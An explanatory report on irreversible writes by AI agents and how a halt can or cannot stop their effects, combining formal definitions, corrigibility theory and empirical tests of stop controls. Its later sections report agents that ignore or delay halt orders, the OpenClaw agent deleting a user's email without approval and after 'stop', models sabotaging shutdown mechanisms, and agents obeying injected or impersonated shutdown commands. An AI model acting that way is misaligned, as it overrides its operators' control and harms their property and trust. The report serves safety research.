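# Irreversible writes by AI agents and the requirement of no effects after a halt

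## What does it mean for an agent to have no effects after a halt?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools. The program carries out any tool calls the model writes and returns the results as input for the model's next turn. Companies use agents to answer customers, update records, pay suppliers and release software. Staff can undo some of the resulting changes but not others, and the difference matters most when a person or a safety system stops an agent partway through its work.

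An obvious requirement is that an agent should have no effects after a halt, but no paper or standard seems to define this phrase. Engineers, lawyers and alignment researchers write instead about cancellation, interruption, revocation, quiescence and abortable plans, and these terms cover different parts of what happens after a stop. The weakest interpretation requires only that the agent start nothing new, while the strongest requires that the world end up as if the agent had never been switched on.

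### From a line of text to a change in the world

A tool call involves at least three systems. The model only outputs text, in this case a structured request that names an operation and its arguments. In the design described in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026), the runtime, which is the program surrounding the model, reads the request, looks up which permission the operation needs, applies its policy, and either performs the operation through the host machine's interfaces or rejects it. If it performs the operation, an external system such as a mail server, a database or a payment service then changes its own state.

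An agent makes an external write when it uses a tool to change state outside its own process and the change persists after the process ends. Adding a row to a database is an external write, but looking up a price is not. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) inventories one agent's 143 tools and sorts their effects into ten classes. Six of these classes, which account for 66 of the tools, leave state that survives a complete reset of the agent: messages it has sent, material it has published, commits to a code repository, changes to outside services, other agents it has started, and activations it has scheduled for later. The proportion will differ for other agents, but the list of classes is a fair guide to what an agent can leave behind.

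Suppose a small firm that sells a software library gives an agent several tasks. At 14:00 the agent edits a file of release notes in its own workspace. At 14:02 it changes a customer's renewal date in a database that the firm backs up every hour. At 14:03 it emails that customer a price. At 14:05 it schedules a job to send payment reminders at 02:00 every day, and at 14:07 it publishes a new version of the library to a public package registry. At 14:10:00 it requests a payment of €900 to a contractor. The owner presses stop one second later, and at 14:10:03 the payment service takes the money from the firm's account. The payment service allows refunds. The registry can withdraw a package but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

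The commit point of a write is the moment after which nobody can prevent it. The payment's commit point is 14:10:03, when the money moves, and the payment is an in-flight write from the request until then. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of stop controls in six agent frameworks, places the commit point where the tool can no longer revoke the action on its own, for example when it hands an email over for delivery. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term "effect frontier" for the last point at which prevention is possible at all. These two points can differ. If the firm's mail server holds outgoing messages for thirty seconds, the email tool loses control of a message at the handover, but an administrator can still delete it during the hold. The later point is better for judging a halt, because a stop could still have worked until then.

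Placing the commit point too early gives false assurance that effects have stopped. Santos-Grueiro first modelled Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages, by assuming that an old permission could have no further effect once every server had applied its withdrawal. But a request that had already passed its permission check still added its message afterwards.

A halt is the event after which the agent should no longer be running, whether it is triggered by an owner, a timer, a spending limit or even an outsider. Hugging Face, an AI platform, was such an outsider in July 2026, when it stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where the intrusion came from (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). The owner's click, the end of the program and the message confirming the stop may be seconds apart, and which one is treated as the halt can determine whether an effect counts as coming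 after it. In the firm's case, the halt is the owner's click at 14:10:01. Khan instead dates a stop from the moment the caller observes it, so if the firm's software had reported "stopped" only at 14:10:04, the payment would have come before the halt by Khan's convention, even though it came after the click. A similar delay occurs in CrewAI, one of the frameworks Khan studied, where a timeout error reaches the caller only after the overdue work has finished and taken effect.

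A carrier is anything that can still cause an effect after the agent stops, such as the nightly reminder job. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list many others, including child processes, delegated credentials, queued records, timers, reservations and webhooks (addresses that one service contacts when something happens in another). Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, adds a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so halting the agent triggers the effect.

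Taken literally, the definition of a carrier would also cover the customer who replies to the email. Zhu and Wang avoid this by counting only objects that preserve, transmit or exercise authority. The reminder job counts because it runs on permission the firm gave the agent, whereas the customer replies on her own behalf. Lu also includes saved instructions, shared memory and altered configurations, since these can affect other agents and programs after the run has ended. This broader definition seems right where several agents share a memory, because an instruction left there can have the same effect as a scheduled job.

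Writes also differ in how far the firm can undo them. The file edit is reversible. Under Metere's test, a write is reversible if a runtime with a recent snapshot of the object can restore its earlier state without anyone else's cooperation. *Parallax* (2026), a design for securing agents, relies on such snapshots before every file overwrite, deletion, configuration change or database write. The payment is compensable, since a refund offsets it, although both transactions stay on record and the contractor had the money in between. The email is irreversible because the customer read it at 14:06 and the firm cannot make her forget the price. Metere uses only two categories, reversible and irreversible, and the payment counts as irreversible because a refund needs the payment service's cooperation. Whether a write is reversible often depends on who controls the store. Deleting a file from the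 workspace is reversible if there is a snapshot, but Metere counts deletion from a remote store outside the runtime's control as irreversible.

### Four readings, from weak to strong

Several papers each define part of the requirement. This report combines their definitions into four readings, ordered by strictness. None of the papers proposes this scale. Below, h is the time of the halt, r(x) is the time at which the agent issues a tool call x, and c(w) is the time at which a write w commits, with c(w) = ∞ if w never commits.

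*No new actions* means that the agent starts nothing after the halt:

r(x) ≤ h for every tool call x.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tests whether a running agent stops when it receives a halt message in the middle of a task. The agent counts as stopped if it issues no further commands. The test task was a read-only check of a server's disk, memory and load, so an agent could fail without having changed anything. By the same criterion, an agent that requested a payment before the halt could pass even if the payment went through afterwards. Even this limited requirement needs an exception in practice. Munirathinam's specification lets the agent complete the minimal step that leaves things in a safe state.

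*No later writes* moves the test from the request to the commit point. If A is the set of writes that the agent's own tool calls make, then

c(w) ≤ h or c(w) = ∞ for every w in A.

Khan states almost exactly this as one clause of the contract that operators assume when they press a stop control: once the caller observes the stop, no further effect of the run occurs. Khan calls a breach of this clause by a cancelled run a "cancellation orphan". The contractor's payment would be one if the firm's software had confirmed the stop before the money moved. The contract does not cover anything the agent finished before the stop, and Khan explicitly excludes rollback, the return of state to what it was before a write.

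*No pending effects* extends the condition to everything that the agent set in motion. If D is the set of writes that its carriers could make, then

c(w) ≤ h or c(w) = ∞ for every w in A and in D, however events unfold after h.

This reading requires that no further effect be possible, so checking the next morning that no reminder went out would not establish it. The job might have failed that night and might run the next. Zhu and Wang define a closely related property, "root-scoped authorization quiescence", as the absence of any remaining path from a withdrawn grant of authority to a new effect. Their version is looser in one respect. A withdrawal cannot reach every outside system at the same instant, so each system has its own cut-off, and h is in effect a different time at each one. A system may accept a write between the central withdrawal and its own cut-off, provided that a record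 accounts for the write. The property also covers only one grant, so work that has a separate, still valid permission may continue.

Santos-Grueiro argues for a weaker condition, "effect closure", under which a carrier may survive if every effect it can reach is covered by its authorisation and accepted by the application's policy. A good argument for this condition is that if the agent had scheduled a nightly backup instead of reminders, the firm might well want the backup to keep running, but under a strict reading it would have to delete the job. However, effect closure requires someone to list the acceptable effects before the halt, and a firm that stops an agent in alarm may no longer trust that list.

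*No lasting effects* takes the phrase in another sense. "Effects after a halt" can mean effects that occur after it or effects that still exist after it, and on the second sense everything the agent did earlier counts as well. Let S(t) be the protected state at time t, meaning whatever part of the world the requirement covers, and let S₀(t) be the same state in a comparison run where the agent never acted. The reading then requires

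S(t) = S₀(t) for every t from some recovery deadline d onwards, with d ≥ h.

*Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an early, related idea. In its example, an AI told to paint a car pink builds self-copying nanomachines to do it. A shutdown button would suspend the AI but might leave the nanomachines running, whereas an abort button would make them quietly destroy themselves. Yudkowsky asks only for "very low net impact" on the world, which is a weaker requirement than equality.

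Matching the comparison run is a stricter standard than restoring the state before the agent began. If a colleague corrected the customer's telephone number at 14:04, restoring the whole database from the 14:00 backup would remove the colleague's change along with the agent's, so the database would differ from the one that would exist if the agent had stayed idle. Someone also has to choose which state the requirement protects. If it protects everything, even the log of the agent's own run is a breach. If it protects only the workspace, a snapshot may be enough. Zhu and Wang exclude rolling back earlier commitments and erasing information that someone has already observed. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) coded 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that they concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving that state than on governing, recovering or relinquishing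 it.

The four readings do not nest perfectly. An agent that keeps issuing calls after the halt breaks "no new actions", but it meets "no later writes" if a gate (a program outside the agent that must admit each write) rejects them all. A database change that commits late breaks "no later writes", but it could still meet "no lasting effects" if the firm rolls it back exactly by the deadline. Such a repair is no defence under Santos-Grueiro's definition of safety, which applies at every stage of the history, so later compensation cannot erase a violation.

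An operator who wants the strongest reading will usually want the weaker ones too, so it is simplest to treat each reading as including those before it. This creates a practical difficulty because restoring files and deleting jobs is itself work. Yudkowsky's abort button leaves a small part of that work to the AI, but under "no new actions" a person or another program has to do all of it.

### The six writes under each reading

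The table applies the readings to the firm's afternoon, with the halt at 14:10:01 and before anyone has started to clean up.

| Write | Commit time | No new actions | No later writes | No pending effects | No lasting effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to workspace file | 14:00 | meets | meets | meets | breaks, until the firm restores the file |
| Change to database row | 14:02 | meets | meets | meets | breaks, until the firm restores the row |
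| Email to customer | 14:03 | meets | meets | meets | breaks, with no way to undo it |
| Nightly reminder job | 14:05 for the schedule entry; the job runs at 02:00 | meets | meets | breaks, until the firm deletes the job | breaks, until the firm deletes the job; any reminders sent remain |
| Published package | 14:07 | meets | meets | meets | breaks; withdrawal leaves downloaded copies |
| Payment to contractor | 14:10:03 | meets | breaks | breaks | breaks; a refund offsets it |

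The agent satisfies "no new actions", even though €900 leaves the account two seconds after the owner's click and reminders will go out overnight. The payment violates "no later writes". The reminder job does not, because the agent's tool call that created the schedule entry had committed five minutes earlier, and the scheduler sends the reminders. Both the payment and the job violate "no pending effects".

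The published package is a harder case than its row suggests. Strangers may install it for months, and its code will run on their machines. It is not a carrier under Zhu and Wang's test, because those people act on their own authority. It would become a carrier if its code used one of the firm's credentials, and withdrawing that credential would then matter more than withdrawing the package.

If a faster stop had taken effect at the payment service by 14:10:02, the money would have stayed in the account and the payment would have satisfied the requirement under every reading. Deleting the reminder job before 02:00 would also remove it from the last two columns. Neither measure would help with the email, because the customer had already known the price for four minutes when the owner pressed stop. If the protected state includes what customers know, the firm could have satisfied the strongest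 reading only with a measure in place before the email left at 14:03.

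## Can the strongest version of the requirement ever be met?

No stop button could have recalled the firm's email, and none can undo an irreversible write that commits before a halt. An agent that is free to make such writes therefore cannot meet the requirement of "no lasting effects". The weaker readings have other limits, because a stop signal takes time to arrive and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program left behind will eventually do.

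### The impossibility argument

Suppose an agent makes a write w, and four things are true:

1. The agent has a tool with which it can make w.
2. The write changes a part of the protected state that lies outside the stores the operator fully controls.
3. Neither the operator nor anyone willing to help the operator can reverse the change.
4. The write commits no later than the halt, so c(w) ≤ h.

A halt can only affect what happens after h. By then the change has already happened (premise 4), and nothing the operator does later will remove it (premises 2 and 3). The change is absent from the comparison run, where the agent never acted, so S(t) differs from S₀(t) at every moment after the halt, whatever recovery deadline the operator chooses.

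The argument also assumes that the change would not have happened anyway and does not wear off. If the protected state covered only open offers, and the price in the email lapsed after 30 days, a 30-day deadline would be met without anyone acting. An operator can't usually count on this.

The argument holds regardless of how the halt works. Perez lists six places where someone might halt an agent, from the model down to the power supply, and notes that even cutting the power does not undo earlier external effects. Cutting the power may also destroy the logs that the operator needs to identify those effects. Lu similarly concludes that a coordinated shutdown of many agents and services can stop only activity that the evaluator still controls.

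Each technical option makes one of the premises false. Removing the email tool makes premise 1 false. Confinement, such as letting the agent write drafts only in a folder the firm controls, makes premise 2 false. Premise 3 is false if the write can be undone, as when a company's internal mail system can recall an unread message from a colleague's inbox. Holding the write back makes premise 4 false, because an email that waits in the outbox until the owner releases it has not committed when the halt comes.

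*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) draws the boundary in nearly the same place. Its recovery guarantee covers an effect only if the system alone can modify the location and can restore it to its earlier state. A payment fails this test, and the paper offers two responses. Withholding delays the payment until the system has durably saved the state that produced it. Compensation restores a coarser state, meaning one where more outcomes count as the same. Compensation doesn't deny any of the four premises. A refund satisfies the requirement only if the firm decides that the account balance matters and the record of the payment and refund doesn't.

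The argument does not apply to some writes that Metere classes as irreversible, because premise 3 also allows for outside help. For example, the owner of a remote server may have a backup of a deleted file and be willing to use it. In practice, few agents come with the means to reverse anything. Ding and colleagues found any kind of rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they coded.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, turn the argument into a statement about probability. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, though the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They suppose that irreversible events, such as a wire transfer, arrive at random at an average rate Λ and take no time to happen. The chance of at least one in a period T is then

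1 − e^(−ΛT)

under every runtime policy, however many monitors the operator installs. Only taking the action out of the agent's reach lowers Λ. At an illustrative rate of one event per 1,000 hours, an agent that runs for 100 hours has a 9.5% chance of causing one.

This result is limited by its assumption that runtime control has no influence on Λ. Nagaraj and Lee defend the assumption on the grounds that a halt helps only if it comes before the commit, and a monitor detects the commit only as it happens. That is right for a halt triggered by the write itself. But a timer that stopped the agent after 50 hours would cut the chance to about 4.9%, and a reviewer who had to approve every transfer would act before the commit without detecting anything. An axiom in an earlier chapter excludes the reviewer, and the paper classes a hard limit at a trading desk's order gateway as prevention. The result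 rules out only the strategy of noticing an irreversible write and then reacting to it.

### The race between a stop and a write

A stop can still prevent writes that are in flight at the halt if it reaches the point where they commit in time. Suppose the owner decides to stop at time h and the signal takes δ seconds to reach that point. The signal can't prevent any write that commits between h and h + δ. At a rate of λ writes a second, up to λδ writes can commit after the decision.

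If an agent makes 20 writes a second and a stop needs 3 seconds to take effect, up to 60 writes can commit after the owner decides to stop it. If one write in 20 is an email to a customer, that includes up to three emails. Cutting the delay to half a second still allows up to ten writes. A shorter delay reduces the number but can't guarantee zero as long as writes go ahead without waiting for permission.

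The total is higher if a monitor has to notice the trouble first. Nagaraj and Lee put the expected detection delay at

Δ × (½ + ln(1/α) / D),

where Δ is the time between readings, α is the tolerated false-alarm level and D is the information that each reading carries about the misbehaviour. In their example of a trading agent, readings 0.1 seconds apart with α = 0.001 and D = 0.2 give a delay of about 3.5 seconds. At 20 writes a second, that would mean another 70 writes before anyone had decided anything. The delay is acceptable in their example because the agent's borrowing takes 20 seconds to drift up to its limit. A single payment gives no such warning.

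Whether there is a race at all depends on where the commit point is. *Cordon* (2026), which applies the idea of database transactions to agents' tool calls, treats an external effect as committed when it is dispatched to a service, user or network address. By that definition, the contractor's payment committed at 14:10:00, a second before the owner clicked, so there was nothing left to stop. However, the payment service could have refused the payment until 14:10:03.

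Even after the halt signal arrives, the operator may not know whether it stopped the payment. Suppose the firm's software sends the payment request and the connection drops before a reply comes back. The request may never have reached the payment service, or the service may have paid but its reply was lost. The software receives no reply in either case, so it can't tell which happened and could be wrong if it reports either that the payment was made or that it wasn't.

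Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, describes this kind of error in a deployed cryptocurrency wallet agent. The agent reported some transactions as failed although they had been recorded on the public ledger. In one case, a retry after such a report duplicated a swap of 200 USDT, a token pegged to the US dollar. The evidence is Yin's own account of 108 write operations, so it shows that the error occurs but is a weak basis for estimating how often.

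In Yin's system, the receiver recognises a repeated request and carries it out only once. This makes it safe to resend a request when the operator wants the payment to go through. Resending is the wrong remedy after a halt, because it would cause the payment if the first request had been lost. The operator instead needs a way to check whether the service carried out the request, or to cancel the request by its identifier.

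The software therefore has to wait before it can truthfully confirm a stop, and how long depends on what it is confirming. If every request carries an expiry time that the payment service enforces, the operator can say after that time that no more requests will take effect, even if the connection is still down. To find out whether the payment was made, the operator needs an answer from the service. The software can meet Khan's contract for stop controls only if it delays its confirmation accordingly. If a button shows "stopped" at once, the message either refers to something narrower, such as the end of the agent's process, or is a guess.

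### What no checker can decide

"No pending effects" covers the whole future after the halt, so a limit from the theory of computation applies, which comes from work on corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky introduced that term in 2015 for AI systems that accept correction. Carey and Everitt quote their four conditions in *Human Control* (2023). A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down even as it creates new subsystems. The last condition covers some carriers, since a sub-agent that ignored the stop would violate it. None of the four requires the system to reverse anything it has already done.

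In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) formalizes these conditions for agents that act over many steps and asks whether anyone could verify them after an attacker has modified the agent. He proves that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility.

The proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The halting problem is to decide whether an arbitrary program eventually finishes. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P, does nothing else in the meantime, and commits a violation if P finishes. An algorithm that could decide whether this agent ever commits a violation would also decide whether P finishes. Nayebi extends the result to oversight schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of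 a judge. These schemes can't give a guarantee that holds for unlimited time either.

Nayebi shows that checking becomes feasible with a time limit. If the verifier fixes a number of steps H in advance, a randomised algorithm can do the check in polynomial time. The test, described in an appendix, simulates the agent repeatedly for up to H steps, adds noise to protect privacy, and passes the agent if the estimated rate of violations is below 1/4. This gives statistical evidence but does not prove that the agent is safe. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of a violation within H steps, but an agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten would normally pass. An agent that waited until step H + 1 to misbehave would normally pass too.

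The undecidability proof also applies to code an agent leaves behind, because that code is itself a program. Suppose that at 14:05 the firm's agent had instead scheduled a script that runs P and emails every customer if P finishes. No general tool can determine, for every such script, whether it will send the emails. The proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory, but checking every state a real server could reach is also impractical. Nayebi's model covers this way around a shutdown. An agent in the model can start a new process from source code, model weights or a prompt, and each new process must itself be corrigible.

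The undecidability result matters less, though, for a firm trying to stop an agent. The reminder job runs a fixed command at a fixed time, so anyone who reads the schedule can see what it will do. More importantly, the firm can delete a script without predicting what it will do. Undecidability is a problem for an operator who wants to remove only the harmful leftovers and keep the harmless ones, as Santos-Grueiro's effect closure would allow. An operator willing to remove everything can ignore it, provided the interface makes it possible to find everything, which some interfaces do not. Withdrawing the credential the script needs to send email also works. If that credential expires after 24 hours anyway, then for email it is enough to check what the script does within those 24 hours.

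### How formal models treat shutdown

Corrigibility theory mostly studies whether an agent would let people shut it down, and its models often leave out what remains in the world afterwards. Nayebi's first proposition is a clear example. It concerns agents that maximise a single reward in environments where they can also tamper with that reward. He proves that no such reward satisfies all the conditions of Soares and colleagues, which he restates as five, across this class of environments. In each environment the agent has an action called OFF, which always takes it from any state to an "absorbing null state", where the reward is zero forever and nothing else happens.

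This model leaves out everything that happens after the agent chooses OFF, including the payment reminders that would go out at 02:00 and the customer who would remember the price. That is a reasonable simplification for Nayebi's purpose, which is to show why an agent that expects more reward from running would avoid OFF, because a null state makes the comparison easy. But a proof that an agent enters the null state is no evidence that its effects then stop.

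Nayebi's own design deals with lasting effects before the halt. The agent asks for human approval before it acts, and a separate term in its objective penalises actions that change how well a range of other goals could still be achieved. In terms of the impossibility argument, both measures are meant to keep irreversible writes from committing.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) treats shutdown as a kind of goal update and constructs goals that give an agent no incentive to resist such updates. Hudson calls a goal interruptible if it is corrigible and the possibility of being interrupted in the middle of an action never changes which actions are best. That possibility therefore gives an agent with such a goal no motive to avoid being stopped. It also gives the agent no reason to prefer a plan that would leave fewer problems if interrupted halfway, such as one that puts the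 irreversible step last.

Carey and Everitt find a related weakness in utility indifference, an older proposal that gives the agent a compensating reward on shutdown so that it neither seeks nor avoids being shut down. Such an agent doesn't prepare for shutdown and may create sub-agents that ignore a shutdown instruction. Under a later variant, causal indifference, the agent plans both for receiving the instruction and for not receiving it, without trying to influence which happens. This agent does have a reason to keep its sub-agents stoppable.

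Carey and Everitt's own definition comes closer to the question of what a shutdown leaves behind. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. It must be obedient, meaning that it and any sub-agents shut down whenever the human asks. It must ensure that the human is vigilant, which means asking for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse in expectation than stopping. And it must be cautious:

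E[U given that S = 0] ≥ 0

Here U is the human's utility, S = 0 means that the agent and its sub-agents have been made to shut down, and zero utility represents a neutral outcome. They prove that an agent meeting all three conditions has non-negative expected utility for the human. They include caution because an agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable that no sensible person would switch it off. Unlike Nayebi's null state, the caution condition can include what happens after the shutdown, such as the blackout that might follow if a system running an electricity network were abruptly switched off.

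However, caution concerns expected harm, and an agent can satisfy it while leaving many permanent effects. Suppose each emailed price is right 99 times in 100 and earns the firm €50, and is wrong once in 100 and costs it €1,000. The expected value is 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 1,000 = €39.50 per email. An agent that sent a hundred of these emails and then shut down harmlessly would count as cautious, although the firm could not take back any of them. "No lasting effects" is the stricter condition. If the world in which the agent never acted is assigned a value of zero, an agent that leaves exactly that world behind is also cautious.

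Caution is also hard to apply because it refers to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt accept that anyone who knew that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have little need for instructions. As a partial substitute, they point to training penalties that favour small or reversible effects. They think a shutdown should ideally end the agent's influence on the world and return control to the user responsibly, but they note that researchers have paid little attention to defining shutdown.

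Researchers disagree about how often agents will resist being shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the standard arguments for expecting resistance in catastrophic situations need substantial further assumptions and evidence. The impossibility argument does not depend on this dispute, because even a perfectly obedient agent cannot take back an email it sent before the halt.

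### What remains possible

A gate can still refuse writes after a halt. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies gates that decide on each action before it commits. Ray proves that if such a gate gets correct answers to any factual questions in the policy, it can enforce exactly those safety policies whose permitted histories it can recognise. A safety policy is one that an agent can only break at a definite point, so there is a particular action for the gate to refuse.

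One of Ray's examples is the rule that after the user revokes access, the agent sends nothing further. To enforce this rule, a gate only has to record whether the user has revoked access. It can always refuse an action safely, because a refused action has no external effect. Analysis is undecidable for some policies with unrestricted counters, but Ray shows that spending caps and revocations belong to a simpler class that an algorithm can analyse.

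Ray also notes that no such gate can enforce a policy that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The gate can't retract a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment would also block agents that were about to confirm. "No lasting effects" has the same problem if it lets an irreversible write through in the hope of a later repair. The operator can avoid this by requiring a person to release each irreversible write before it commits, a stricter rule that a gate can enforce.

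Under that rule, the firm could have met the strongest reading for everything its agent did on its own that afternoon. At 14:10:01 the email, the package and the payment would still have been held for the owner's approval. The firm could have discarded them, restored the file and the database row, and deleted the reminder job. The effects of anything the owner had already released would have remained, as with any other email or payment, and the firm would have to count the release as the owner's decision.

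All of this depends on every write passing through the gate, and on the gate checking each one close enough to the commit point. If the gate had approved the contractor's payment at 14:10:00 and the payment service had taken the money at 14:10:03, a revocation at 14:10:01 would have come too late for the gate to block the payment, but the service could still have stopped it.

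## What happens today when someone stops an agent?

At 14:10:01 the firm's owner could have typed "stop" into the chat, used the stop function of the software that runs the agent, or cut off the model, the server or the power. Typing "stop" works only if the model receives the message and follows it. The effect of the stop function depends on how the software treats work already under way, and cutting the power affects only the machines on that supply.

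### Telling the agent to stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on the social network X how an agent had started deleting her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on the user's own computer and takes orders through messaging apps. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The agent began deleting messages anyway and kept going after she repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

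Yue explained that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes compaction as replacing old conversation with a summary so that the conversation fits the model's context limit, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The summary left out the instruction to wait, so the model kept working with no record of being told to ask first. One of Joshi's design rules would guard against this by having the program reload standing rules from their source after every summary and carry over the user's messages word for word, up to a size limit.

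The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting without approval, but not why it ignored the later orders to stop. Those orders may not have reached the model in time. Joshi writes that when a message arrives while an agent is working, the program can hold it until the current job ends, insert it at the next step, or refuse it. If the program holds the message, the model reads "stop" only after finishing the work the user wanted to interrupt.

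An agent may not stop even when the halt order arrives promptly. In the server-check experiment described earlier, Munirathinam let each agent run one or two commands, then told it to issue no more, report what it had done and return control to its operator. This order appeared at the end of a command's output in half the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half. None of the 40 agents stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining task.

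The position of the halt did affect whether the agents noticed it. All 20 agents that received it in the conversation mentioned it, but none of the 20 that received it in command output did. The agents that mentioned it tended to finish the check and write their summary before reporting that someone had asked them to stop.

Those agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. When Munirathinam repeated the test with halts in command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, and GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. So the failure isn't universal, but an operator has to test a given model before assuming it will stop. All three models are also fairly old.

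### Do current models comply?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers cut off recordings of agents at work at a chosen point, added a shutdown request and recorded how the model responded. With seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six kinds of request and ten positions per recording, this came to 63,000 tests. Each request carried a digital signature, and the model could ask the test program to check that the request came from a trusted operator.

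Most models complied nearly every time. The overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on a set of software repairs, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on the command-line tasks. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the program had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine.

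Non-compliance was usually much higher in separate runs where the request arrived as plain text with no signature. On the command-line tasks, it rose from 0% to 23% for Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen. In 385 of the 502 failures in these unsigned runs, the agent carried on with its task without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of the failures.

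An agent is sometimes right to ignore an unsigned order, because it also reads text written by strangers. Biyani and colleagues hid 32 fake shutdown requests per model in files and query results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the fakes. Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. Perez describes a real deployment in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. He then ordered the agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges, and it complied.

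The wording of a request matters too. Among unsigned requests, the ones that failed most often told the agent that it had nearly used up its token budget (its allowance of text) and should stop. Some models took this as a reason to hurry. In one of the signed tests, Kimi K3 responded: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

These low rates come from tests in which the model had no reason to expect that stopping would be difficult or have drawbacks. In earlier experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez summarises, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Perez cautions that such scenarios are stylised and that models often suspect they are being tested, so the figure does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

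The program that runs an agent can stop it without relying on the model's cooperation. Munirathinam wrote a version of the agent loop that scans every tool result for the halt marker and, if it finds one, ends the loop before the model's next turn. It stopped all 120 agents across six models, with no false alarms in 60 runs without a halt. When the same models only received the request, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials and took 195 further actions in total. The perfect score is expected because the loop can't continue once the program finds the marker. But the program checks for the marker only when a tool returns its result, so it can't interrupt a payment or a long command already in progress.

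### What the frameworks' stop functions do

Many developers build agents on a framework, a library that supplies the loop and the functions for controlling it. A developer can usually make the agent wait for approval, cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan tested these functions in six open-source frameworks against the contract mentioned earlier, which has four clauses:

- **B1, approval:** while a run waits for a person's decision, none of its writes that need approval takes effect.
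- **B2, rejection:** a write that the person rejects never takes effect.
- **B3, resumption:** when a run continues after a pause, each write happens at most once.
- **B4, cancellation and timeout:** once the caller observes the stop, no further write of the run takes effect.

No framework formally promises these clauses. Khan infers them from function names, documentation and advice to developers. For example, LangGraph's documentation describes a function to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which suggests that the whole run pauses. In practice, one branch can wait while another continues. Khan therefore calls the failures mismatches between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves it to the frameworks' maintainers to say whether they are bugs.

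For each way of breaking the contract, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could reveal it. The workflows used no language model, and ordinary functions stood in for tools. Each function added a log entry at the point where a real write would commit, so Khan could see when each write happened and how many times. Tests like these can prove that a failure exists, but not how often it occurs in practice.

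No framework kept the whole contract. In the table, "yes" means that the failure occurred.

| Framework and version | Write during an approval pause | Repeated write on resuming | Write after cancellation | Write after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | yes | yes | yes, if the tool runs in a separate thread | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | yes | no | yes, if the tool runs in a separate thread | no |
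| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | yes | no | yes, if the tool runs in a separate thread | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | yes | no | yes, if the tool runs in a separate thread | no; it refuses time limits on tools it cannot cancel |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | no approval step before a tool runs | not applicable or not tested | yes | the write lands before the timeout error appears |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

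LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the first column shows the same failure in four independent designs. CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test.

#### A parallel write during an approval pause

Suppose the firm's agent decides to pay the contractor and email the customer in the same step, and the workflow pauses the payment's branch for approval. The owner sees that the run has paused and takes a minute to think. Meanwhile the email's branch continues, and the customer receives the email before the owner clicks "reject". Clause B1 fails when the email goes out, and B2 fails as soon as the owner rejects the payment.

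The owner couldn't prevent this by answering faster, because in every failing test the parallel write finished within the step that raised the pause, before the framework returned control to anyone who could answer. In a demonstration with a real web request, the request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find out which writes take effect while a run is paused for approval. All 577 writes due to run in parallel with the approval request, in the same step, took effect during the pause. None of the 363 writes that came after the approval on the same path did, nor did any of the 331 parallel writes due in a later step. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid the problem by placing every consequential write after its own approval, rather than relying on one approval request to hold back everything else in the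 run.

Khan next tested four live models in LangGraph, running each of three tasks 100 times per model. The tasks tended to make models request several actions at once. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a write took effect during the approval pause. Of these runs, 133 were with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. When Khan sent every write through SoundGate, an external gate built to fix the problem, none took effect during the pause.

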